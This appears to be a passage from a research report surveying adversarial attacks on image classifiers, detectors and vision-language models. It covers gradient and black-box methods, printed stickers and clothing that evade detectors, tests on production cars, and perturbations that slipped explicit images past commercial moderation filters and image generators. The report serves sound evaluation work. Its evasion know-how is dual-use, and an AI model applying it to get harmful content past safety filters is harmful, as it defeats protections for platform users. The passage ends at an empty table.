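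Carlini and Wagner tested a version of their method that limits the largest change to any pixel value. It succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs they tried, with target classes chosen at random. The largest change averaged 0.6 per cent of the full range, or about 1.5 steps out of 255. A single gradient-sign step produced the chosen class only 2 per cent of the time, even though they searched for the best step size for each image. Changes this small are hard to preserve because image files store whole steps, so saving the picture rounds the perturbation. Earlier work had mostly ignored this problem, but Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it survived rounding.

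Their main target was defensive distillation, an early defence that had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. The defender trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce its probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant, such as 100, before converting them into probabilities. The second network learns to produce much larger raw scores to compensate. After training, the defender removes the division, and the winning class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, even though adversarial examples still existed.

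Carlini and Wagner computed gradients from the raw scores instead, and their attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tested. They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection, although on CIFAR-10 it raised the average Euclidean size of the change from 0.33 to 0.60. Distillation had appeared to stop 199 in 200 earlier attacks, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

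### Three ways to attack without the weights

An attacker without access to the target model's internals can't compute its gradient and needs a replacement for it. The landmark experiments from 2016 to 2018 are useful for showing how each method works and what resources it requires, but not for estimating success against a current system.

One replacement for the target's gradient is the gradient of a surrogate model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had an online service called MetaMind train a classifier on MNIST digits, then attacked it using only the labels it returned. They trained a surrogate on 150 digits labelled by the target, altered those digits in the directions that changed the surrogate's answer fastest, and had the target label the new variants too. Each of six rounds doubled the collection, which by their formula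 comes to 150 × 2⁶ = 9,600 queries. The surrogate was only 81 per cent accurate, but the target misread 84.24 per cent of the digits they perturbed using it. With a second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they used 6,400 queries and the target misread 78.72 per cent of the perturbed digits.

These numbers should be discounted somewhat because each pixel value could move by 30 per cent of the full range, nearly ten times the budget of 8 steps out of 255 that is common for photographs. The classifier also misread about 5 per cent of digits even without an attack. The main advantage of a surrogate is that, once it is trained, the attacker can perturb any number of images without querying the target again.

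If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient directly. The attacker adds faint random noise to the image, then subtracts the same noise from the original, and records the wanted class's score each time. If the class scores 0.31 with the noise added and 0.29 with it subtracted, the noise points slightly in the direction that raises the score. Averaging many such noise patterns, each weighted by its difference in score, gives an approximate gradient that PGD can use. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested this on Inception v3, a public ImageNet network, with a random target class for each image and pixel changes of up to 5 per cent of the full range. They also adapted the method for attackers who get less information from the target.

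| What the attacker sees | Images that reached the target class | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Only the top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Only the top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores made little difference to the success rate but multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial service of the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels only. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google's commercial image-labelling service, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that a single image took about 20,000 queries. All these attacks were targeted, which makes them harder than evading a filter.

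The last method needs only yes-or-no answers. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, started from an image that already got a wrong answer from the model, such as random noise, and moved it gradually towards the original photograph. They kept a move only if the model still gave a wrong answer. Since every image they kept fooled the model, success is measured by how close the final image comes to the original. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, and the changes were about as small as those of the best attacks with full access to the model.

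A less demanding attacker can stop much earlier. In one run, the search started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Two commercial recognisers, one for brands and one for celebrities, were harder to fool than the public networks. Most perturbations against them had a typical change of roughly 8 to 25 steps per pixel value, and some left faintly visible noise.

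Yes-or-no searches can also find weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network seemed very robust to PGD when they limited the Euclidean size of the change, but Brendel and colleagues' method showed that it was considerably more fragile. PGD probably missed this because the network had learned to cut off faint pixel values in a way that flattened the gradient. Later yes-or-no attacks need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) reports a high success rate with few queries on six ImageNet networks, outperforming four earlier methods.

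In laboratory experiments, researchers usually ignore how many queries an attack makes, or count them without considering whether anyone would notice. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that such heavy querying looks nothing like normal use and that simple monitoring could stop many published attacks before they succeed, though they accept that this may not work for every application. Their objection is particularly strong for automated enforcement, because each query to a platform's filter is an upload of the banned picture. If the filter refuses thousands of a user's uploads, the user will probably lose the account long before the attack is complete.

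### Why perturbations transfer, and when they fail to

Transferring adversarial examples from a public model requires no queries to the target, which makes it the most plausible method against a system that gives little feedback. It works to the extent that the two models respond to the same patterns. Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients were correlated with the target's, so a change to the image that increased one model's error tended to increase the other's.

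A perturbation computed on one model is more likely to fool another if it pushes the image well past the first model's decision boundary, because the two models' boundaries don't coincide exactly. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and computed perturbations that made the first network score the wrong class above the others by an increasing margin. The share that also fooled the second network rose steadily with the margin, to nearly 100 per cent. Using the smallest perturbation that works is therefore best when the target model is known, but makes an attack on an unknown model less likely to succeed.

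Adversarial examples meant to produce a particular wrong label (targeted) transfer to other models less easily than those meant to cause any error (untargeted). *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a large study by Liu and others, who found that untargeted examples transferred readily but targeted ones rarely kept their intended label. This limitation matters little for evading a filter.

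Perturbations computed on one network can lose most of their effect on another that was trained differently. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD-perturbed images, and it classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Seven-step PGD with full access to the network reduced its accuracy to 50.0 per cent. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2 per cent. Those computed on a network with the same design and training data, but trained only on the unaltered images, reduced it only to 86.0 per cent.

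In tests by Papernot and colleagues, perturbations made with a surrogate of the same design as the target fooled the target 75.74 per cent of the time, while the rates for eight other surrogate designs ranged from 43.48 to 65.95 per cent. The researchers judged that the surrogate's design had a limited effect, but given these differences, that conclusion could be doubted.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied such mismatches systematically, after trying to test large companies' image services and not knowing what data to train a surrogate on. An outsider usually doesn't know where the target's training images came from, which architecture it uses, or how the classes were balanced in training. The surrogate can match the target or differ from it on each of these, which gives eight combinations, from a surrogate that matches on all three to one that matches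 on none.

One study built two-way classifiers for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, it used one set of images collected through Google and another through Bing, both checked by hand. It trained three architectures at four levels of class balance and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks were noticeably less successful when the attacker's model differed from the target in image source, architecture or class balance. Class balance could matter a great deal, though most earlier studies had kept the classes equal. The two image sets were more alike than an attacker's and a target's would be in practice, because the same people had selected and cleaned both.

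Alecci and colleagues also found that attacks seemed to work better when directed at the rarer class. Banned pictures are probably the rarer class in the training data of many filters, so class imbalance may help an evader even if it makes building the surrogate harder. They also tested six simple image transformations alongside the optimised attacks and concluded that simple obfuscation is effective. An evader who knows little about the target may therefore gain little by computing a perturbation.

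*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives a starker comparison, with success at 33 per cent or lower when the attacker's knowledge is imperfect and 100 per cent with full access. The review takes the 33 per cent figure from *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which studies an attacker who doesn't know the target's data. White-box results therefore shouldn't be quoted as if they described outsiders. But outsiders can exceed 33 per cent. The MetaMind attack did far better in 2016, though with a huge budget and an easy task. Even a one-in-three chance may be enough for someone who can try several pictures at little risk.

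*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the framework of Alecci and colleagues to detectors of manipulated faces, but keeps only the four combinations in which class balance matches. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out one of the mismatches that had reduced attackers' success the most.

### Results on current vision models

The most important recent result suggests that perturbations can transfer well between models. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary PGD to perturb images against a group of public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They then tested the images on commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a nudity check, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models. They did not try to develop a better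 attack because they wanted to know whether methods from 2016 and 2017 were enough.

They attribute the transfer to the stage of processing that the perturbation affects. Attacks that hide instructions in a picture, or try to make a model break its own rules, transfer unreliably because they depend on how a particular model responds to the picture's content. A perturbation that makes one person look like another affects an earlier stage, in which the model converts pixels into a description it can use. That stage appears to be similar across models from different companies. In the terms of Alecci and colleagues, a public image model may now match a commercial one more closely than a home-made surrogate did in 2021 or 2023. This is an inference, since the companies don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to check it.

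The success rates range from 22 to 100 per cent and cover tasks of very different difficulty, so a single "success rate on current models" would not mean much. Zhang and colleagues call their rates strict lower bounds, because a motivated attacker could try many images in private and publish only one that worked. This reasoning applies to a chatbot that anyone can query, but less well to a filter that never explains its decisions or an identity check that locks the applicant out after a few failures. In those cases the attacker has to succeed without such testing, so the rate for a single attempt is the relevant one.

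The result is still strong evidence that scale has not solved the problem, because old methods fooled models far more capable than the networks of 2016. It is weaker evidence about enforcement systems such as plate readers and face matchers, which may use small, specialised models unlike any public one.

### Whether people are unaffected

Nearly all these experiments assume that people would read the altered image correctly, but few test this. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. Some of their altered digits look visibly different from the originals, and the worst is a 7 that the network classifies as a 6. If large enough changes are allowed, the assumption fails completely. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half the full range can turn every picture into the same plain grey. A classifier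 that mislabels the grey image has not been fooled in any meaningful sense, since a person would mislabel it too.

Smaller perturbations can also influence people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled a group of ten networks while changing each pixel value by at most 32 steps out of 255. They showed viewers each picture for roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further visual processing, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Viewers made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down version degrades the picture just as much, so poorer image quality alone can't explain the errors.

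Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for example a vase of flowers perturbed towards "cat" in one copy and towards "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than the 50 per cent expected from chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps. The preference was slight and the question forced a choice, so the result is not evidence that people mistake the vase for a cat, as the networks do.

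Adversarial perturbations can therefore affect people. But neither study gives reason to doubt that unhurried viewers still read the image correctly when the perturbation budget is small. The 2018 result gives more reason for caution about large budgets, particularly when an experiment counts every machine error as a success without showing the images to people.

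## Physical experiments: printed signs, glasses and stickers

A plate reader or an identity check, unlike the models in digital experiments, takes its own picture, so an attacker who doesn't tamper with the camera can only alter what is in front of it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties this creates for the attacker. Distance, angle, light and weather vary from one picture to the next. The attacker can mark a road sign but can't control its background. A change of one or two brightness steps may be too faint for the sensor to record, and printers reproduce some colours badly or not at all. A moving camera also takes many pictures of the same object, and a perturbation that works in one may fail in the next.

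### What a printer and a phone camera destroy

Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss under mild conditions. They printed original and perturbed ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight on in ordinary indoor light, and used software to crop out each picture. They had full access to the network, Inception v3, but did not adapt the perturbations to survive printing and photography. Each row of the table is based on about 100 randomly chosen photographs.

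| Attack and budget (steps out of 255) | Perturbed files read correctly | Perturbed prints read correctly | Successful perturbations that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One gradient-sign step, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Repeated small steps, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated small steps, 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
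| Repeated steps towards the least likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

At a budget of 16, the attack that worked best on image files worked worst on prints. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. In the last row, the network classified 76.8 per cent of the unaltered prints correctly, only one percentage point more than the perturbed ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The network's confidence when fooled by a file did not reliably predict whether the perturbation would survive. When the researchers kept only images whose files had fooled the network with at least 80 per cent confidence, the single-step perturbations survived more often but the repeated-step ones survived less often.

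They then tested individual distortions on image files. Changing brightness or contrast had little effect on the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could each undo many of them, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the repeated-step methods. Compression can therefore weaken an attack even when no camera is involved.

### Optimising the average over many views

An attacker who expects these distortions can plan for them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the single image in the usual calculation with an average over many simulated views:

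maximise E[ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over random transformations t

Here x is the original and x′ the altered version. Each t is one way the camera might see the object, such as rotated, further away, in dimmer light or with sensor noise. P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and d measures how different the two versions look from the same view. The constant λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping the two versions alike. Nobody can average over every possible view, so the algorithm draws a new random batch at each step and follows the gradient of the batch's average.

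Suppose there are only three views, and ignore the second term. One pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 from the left and right. The average logarithm is (−0.01 − 4.61 − 4.61)/3, or about −3.07. Another pattern gives 0.60 from all three views, for an average of −0.51. The method selects the second pattern, although the first is far better from the front.

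In simulation, Athalye and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network assigned the wrong class they had chosen 96.4 per cent of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface colours and photographed each 100 times from varied viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as another wrong class in 31 and as a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

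A perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views, which is one reason patterns made for the physical world are usually visible.

### Glasses and a stop sign

Attacks with printed glasses are easier, because the wearer can stand still and face the camera. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition by a face-recognition system or pass for another person. They worked mainly with white-box access, but also demonstrated similar techniques for black-box systems and for avoiding face detection. The attacker can alter only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount, whereas the usual attack makes small changes across the whole image. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up, explains how the researchers included practical goals in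 the calculation, such as frames that an ordinary printer can produce.

Eykholt and colleagues point out that pose, distance and light varied little in the glasses experiments. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about street cameras. They are more relevant to identity checks, where the applicant looks into a phone at close range, although the applicant normally lacks white-box access to the model.

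Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs for their own experiment because the conditions are harder. They optimised the perturbation over simulated changes and real photographs taken at different distances and angles, penalised colours that a printer couldn't match, and confined the perturbation to black and white stickers. They had full access to the target classifier, which they had trained on 17 types of US road sign and which was 91 per cent accurate.

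In the laboratory, the classifier labelled the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 images, taken from 5 to 40 feet (about 1.5 to 12 metres) away. Some results were close, and in one image the classifier scored the speed limit at 37 per cent and the stop sign at 31 per cent. A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti, produced the intended label in 10 of 15 images. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The first design produced the speed limit in 84.8 per cent of those frames, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the error. On a second network, a similar attack succeeded in 80 per cent of laboratory images and 87.5 per cent of video frames.

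### Finding the sign as well as reading it

All these tests used images cropped by hand to show the sign. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer an average of 70 per cent of the time on the first network and 60 per cent on the second. It produced a wrong answer of any kind 90 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively.

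A camera on a car or a pole captures whole scenes rather than cropped signs, so it needs a detector. A classifier only labels the picture it receives, while a detector searches the whole frame and proposes many boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. To fool a classifier with a cropped sign, the attacker only needs one wrong label to score slightly higher than the right one. To hide the sign from a detector, the attacker has to suppress every box that covers it well enough to count as a detection, while the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame.

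Researchers usually judge whether a detector's box matches the true box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, with one half as a common cut-off. Eykholt and colleagues cite 2017 work by Lu and others that found detectors of the time resistant to altered road signs. Eykholt's team later adapted the sticker method to fool detectors, so detection makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

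### Patches and clothing against person detectors

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the printed patch for hiding people from detectors to work by Thys and others in 2019. The attacker simulates the patch on many photographs of people and adjusts it to lower the highest score the detector gives any box. A flat patch has to face the camera, so most early physical tests used photographs of people taken only from the front. Later researchers covered whole garments with repeating patterns, then optimised clothing on a three-dimensional model of a person seen from many sides.

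Zhang, Hu and colleagues made a shirt and trousers printed with an adversarial pattern and filmed two people turning in circles four metres from the camera. A widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, failed to find the wearer in 96 per cent of the frames. Depending on which of nine defences was added, it failed in 65 to 98 per cent. The clothes worked least well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.

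The attack's success depended heavily on what the attacker knew. Clothes optimised only against the undefended detector succeeded in 5.5 per cent of frames against a version trained on perturbed images. The more successful set was optimised against the undefended detector and two defended versions together, so those three were white-box targets, and the other seven defences tested whether the attack transferred. Digital results also did not reliably predict physical ones. A defence called Jedi performed best against these clothes in simulation, but on film the clothes beat it in 87.5 per cent of frames, and four other defences did better.

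Comparisons with unoptimised patterns show that the optimisation mattered. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' simulations, the undefended detector's average precision (a combined measure of missed people and false detections) was 88.5 per cent with a random texture and 0.03 per cent with the optimised one. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its clothing succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Adding a second type of sensor may not prevent evasion. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothing designed to evade detectors that combine visible light with heat. Five volunteers wore it in small groups, and it evaded several such detectors in comparisons with ordinary clothing and random patterns.

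Most tests score individual frames, but a surveillance system can watch a person for minutes. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou and Chan (2025) argue that patterns optimised frame by frame fail to hide the wearer throughout a long video, because the body moves and the cloth folds. They optimised patterns over whole simulated walks and report that the printed garments reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

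Some recent physical evidence is much thinner than the simulations that accompany it:

- *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a pilot with a printed patch on bottles under four conditions, at distances of about half a metre. In two of them the detector still reported a bottle but put the box in the wrong place.
- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered road signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.
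- *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a real speed-limit sign, photographed from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary classifiers read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with the proposed defence did so in 12 of 16.

*AdvScene* (2026) points out that such tests generally don't show how a finished patch behaves from positions the researchers never photographed. Averaging over views helps them make a better patch, but it doesn't provide this information.

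### Tests on cars in production

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the sign recognition in a real car without access to its model. They used their own classifiers to compute about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a television, and photographed the screen from different angles. About 100 signs fooled a separate classifier from more than 90 per cent of the usable angles. The researchers picked some of these by eye, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel.

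Around 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. These signs had already been through a long selection, so an attacker who printed the first design would do much worse. Morgulis and colleagues also counted a sign as a failure if the car did not react to it. Someone trying to hide a sign or a number plate would count that as a success, so the figure is of little use for judging how well hiding works.

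Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested directly whether attacks could hide signs from four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They reproduced three published attacks, including the detector version of the sticker method, and computed each on two surrogate models. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, and the other three recognised only one of the two, which made five pairings of car and sign type and 30 combinations in total. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

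Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, but both hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models. The researchers ran each combination only three times and had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code. Even so, the car's repeated failure to detect the sign shows that such attacks can work, but the low success rate does not suggest that they generally do.

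Wang and colleagues found part of a possible explanation in how cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed in every period long enough for the car to recognise and store the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed in only one. If there are m such periods and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, then

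chance of hiding the sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working in each of five periods, it hides a sign in all five about 3 per cent of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one about 97 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to the sticker method with white-box access, the method's success rate fell from an average of 56.8 per cent across distances to 6.6 per cent. The stickers worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

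The formulas treat the periods as independent, but a sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next, which would make hiding easier than the product implies. Memory also can't explain all of the failures. All six attacks on the stop sign failed against the one car without memory, and both successes were against a car that had it. The asymmetry still matters for any enforcement system that keeps the best of several readings, because hiding a violation would require every reading to fail, while causing a false alarm would require only one error.

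### RAND's test from the air

RAND, a US research organisation, produced the most sceptical assessment of physical attacks in a study for the Department of Defense, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the vehicle. They computed the patches with full access to three detection models. Applied digitally, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage, the printed patches confused the models about where the Jeep was, but only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up.

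Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. They estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at military surveillance distances. They also calculate that if an attack succeeded in 99 per cent of frames, the software would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that the other 1 per cent of frames are spread fairly evenly through the video.

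They also argue that simpler methods often work better, but their comparison used sound rather than images. The accuracy of a speaker-identification system fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent under an optimised attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate. However, the optimised attack had been designed to fool transcription software, so the comparison favoured the simpler methods. For images, the clothing experiments suggest the opposite, since random patterns and ordinary camouflage barely affected person detectors.

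RAND also bases its conclusion on "high knowledge requirements", but its own digital test only partly supports this. With full knowledge of a small image classifier, the researchers cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, but an attack made without access to its design or training data still cut it to 18 per cent. The drone test was also limited, because none of the models had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the vehicle a building even without a patch. The study covered only a few combinations of model and attack, and did not test attempts to cause false alarms. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that researchers in this area have only recently begun to focus on the gap between digital and physical results.

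A fixed roadside camera photographs a car from a few metres away and at a predictable angle, so distance, which made RAND's patches fail against aerial surveillance, matters much less. But a driver with a patterned number plate wouldn't have the white-box access that RAND gave its attackers.

### Whether anybody sees the pattern

A common objection to physical attacks is that a bright patch or a strange shirt may fool the camera but is obvious to people. Researchers have tried to make their patterns look ordinary. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs, and Morgulis and colleagues used only shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage. Morgulis and colleagues relied on their own judgment of how visible the changes were, which is weak evidence of what a passing driver would notice.

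Many systems have no person watching for odd-looking patches. In the scenario Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues use in their study, software scans far more material than people could, and analysts review only what it flags. If the software misses a vehicle, no analyst sees the picture, however odd the patch looks. The same applies to a camera that sends only suspected violations to a clerk. Human review is a much stronger safeguard against false alarms, because the reviewer sees the flagged picture and can notice the pattern and dismiss the case.

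A conspicuous pattern is also risky to use repeatedly. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend running several models at different image scales and sending disagreements to a person, who would then see some of the missed pictures. They add that once an operator has noticed a pattern, updating the model against that particular example is often trivial. This may not matter to an evader who needs to get past a camera once, but someone who drives past it every day depends on nobody ever reviewing the pictures.

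## Tests on commercial content-moderation services

When someone uploads a picture to a website, the moderation model receives the pixels they chose, although the website may shrink or compress the file first. An adversarial pattern therefore doesn't have to survive printing, a camera lens or changing light. Websites can rent moderation models from suppliers such as Amazon, Google or OpenAI. Researchers can rent them too, so they can test a product in use without posting anything publicly.

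### From category scores to a decision

A moderation service rates each image in several categories, such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three services that report their ratings differently. OpenAI's gives a score and a yes-or-no answer for each category, plus an overall yes or no. Amazon's returns a list of labels, each with a confidence score. Google's rates five categories in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

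The website needs a rule that turns these ratings into a decision. A simple one sets a threshold tₖ for each category k and flags an image with scores sₖ if

sₖ ≥ tₖ for at least one category k

If the threshold is 0.80 for sexual content and 0.60 for violence, an image that scores 0.75 and 0.65 respectively breaks the rule because of its violence score alone. An evader therefore has to bring the score in every category below its threshold.

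When a service lets customers decide which results count as a flag, an outside tester has to choose a rule. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as flagged if Amazon's service returned any label, or if Google's rated a relevant category "likely" or "very likely". Under this rule, an altered image whose Google rating drops from "likely" to "possible" counts as having evaded the filter, though a cautious website might still hold it for review.

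The tester also can't see how the service reached its answer. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, point out that a service may combine a classifier with object detection, image segmentation and sometimes human judgement. When an altered image passes, the tester knows only that the combined system accepted it. A test on a rented service doesn't show what a website would do next, such as checking the account's history.

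An evader who knows which moderation service a website rents can test pictures on that service first, so the website's operators never see the failed attempts.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate leaves out images that the service didn't flag in the first place:

attack success rate = (images flagged before the change and passed after it) / (images flagged before the change)

Suppose a tester submits ten banned pictures and the service flags eight. The tester then blurs all ten, and the service flags only six, all from the original eight. The blur changed two of those eight decisions, so the attack success rate is 25 per cent. Four blurred pictures got through, but the service had already missed two of them before the blur.

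The formula separates the effect of the attack from the service's ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show how close each decision was. With a threshold of 0.80, a picture that scored 0.81 counts as much as one that scored 0.99, although almost any disturbance might push the first below the threshold. Two studies of the same attack on the same service can therefore get different rates just because one started with clearer violations.

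### Perturbations computed on public models

Zhang and colleagues tried to evade filters with optimised perturbations. Their method relies on image encoders, the part of a vision model that turns pixels into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. Within a budget of 8 steps, they altered explicit pictures until several public encoders gave them embeddings close to that of a photograph of a toy. If a commercial model's encoder relates pictures to one another in a similar way, the perturbation transfers, and the model responds as if it had received the photograph of the toy.

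In one test, researchers altered ten explicit pictures so that an image classifier would treat them like photographs of toys. They made ten versions of each picture, each based on a different toy photograph, using five photographs of each of two kinds of toy. Both of the commercial nudity filters that had flagged the originals classified the 100 altered files as neutral, with an average confidence of about 91 per cent.

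The researchers also asked three commercial image generators to draw a cartoon version of each picture. All three rejected every original but accepted between 70 and 100 per cent of the altered files, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. Averaged over both kinds, the three acceptance rates were 82, 92 and 94 per cent. The researchers found that the cartoons still contained the explicit content, which is surprising because a generator that detected only a toy should have drawn a toy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check depends on the embedding, while the drawing component uses the visible picture.

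The same method got 86 per cent of altered portraits past one generator's ban on depicting public figures. In other tests, it led chatbots to recommend inferior products and to call a dangerous medicine safe.

The filter result is striking, but the 100 files are ten versions each of only ten pictures, so they are not 100 independent trials. If ten randomly chosen pictures all got past a filter, its true failure rate on such pictures could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The rate could be lower still here, because the researchers picked suitable starting pictures and targets by hand. They say that they did not cherry-pick their examples, and they report rates over every pairing, but they selected the pictures before pairing them.

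Other tests in the same paper suggest where the method might fail. In the experiments that swapped one public figure for another, halving the budget to 4 steps reduced targeted success almost to zero. Pictures with prominent text were also harder to disguise, probably because the models recognize text well, and the researchers had to raise the budget to 32 steps for photographs of medicine boxes. The perturbations also left visible noise. Three chatbots used it to identify which of two portraits had been altered, even though they took the altered portrait and its original for two different people. A service that looked for such noise might catch some of these files, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that on the explicit pictures.

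### Seven simple transformations

Alecci and colleagues instead applied seven simple transformations that were not computed from any model: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise and three fixed colour changes. All seven are simple obfuscation in this report's terms. The study took about 600,000 queries, mostly because the researchers tried many strengths of blur and noise on thousands of images, but an uploader who applies one colour change needs no queries.

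The comparison of the three services used a random sample of 1,000 images from a large research collection of pornography. Each service flagged between 912 and 985 of the original images. The success rate of the fixed colour changes on the flagged images ranged from 0.81 per cent (8 of 985) to 43.97 per cent (423 of 962).

The top of that range is an outlier. Of the nine combinations of three colour changes and three services, eight had success rates below 9 per cent, and the median was 3.12 per cent. One service was evidently weak against one colour change, and its supplier could probably reduce that weakness by training on such images. For the other combinations, an uploader would usually fail. At a success rate of 8 per cent, someone who posts 12 pictures can expect about one to get through and 11 to be caught, which makes the attack risky on a website that suspends accounts.

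The researchers then tested OpenAI's service on two more collections. One was *UnsafeBench*, which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) assembled from about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of harm. The other was 11,605 memes that Meta had published for research on hateful content.

| Collection | Images the service flagged | Success of the three colour changes |
|---|---|---|
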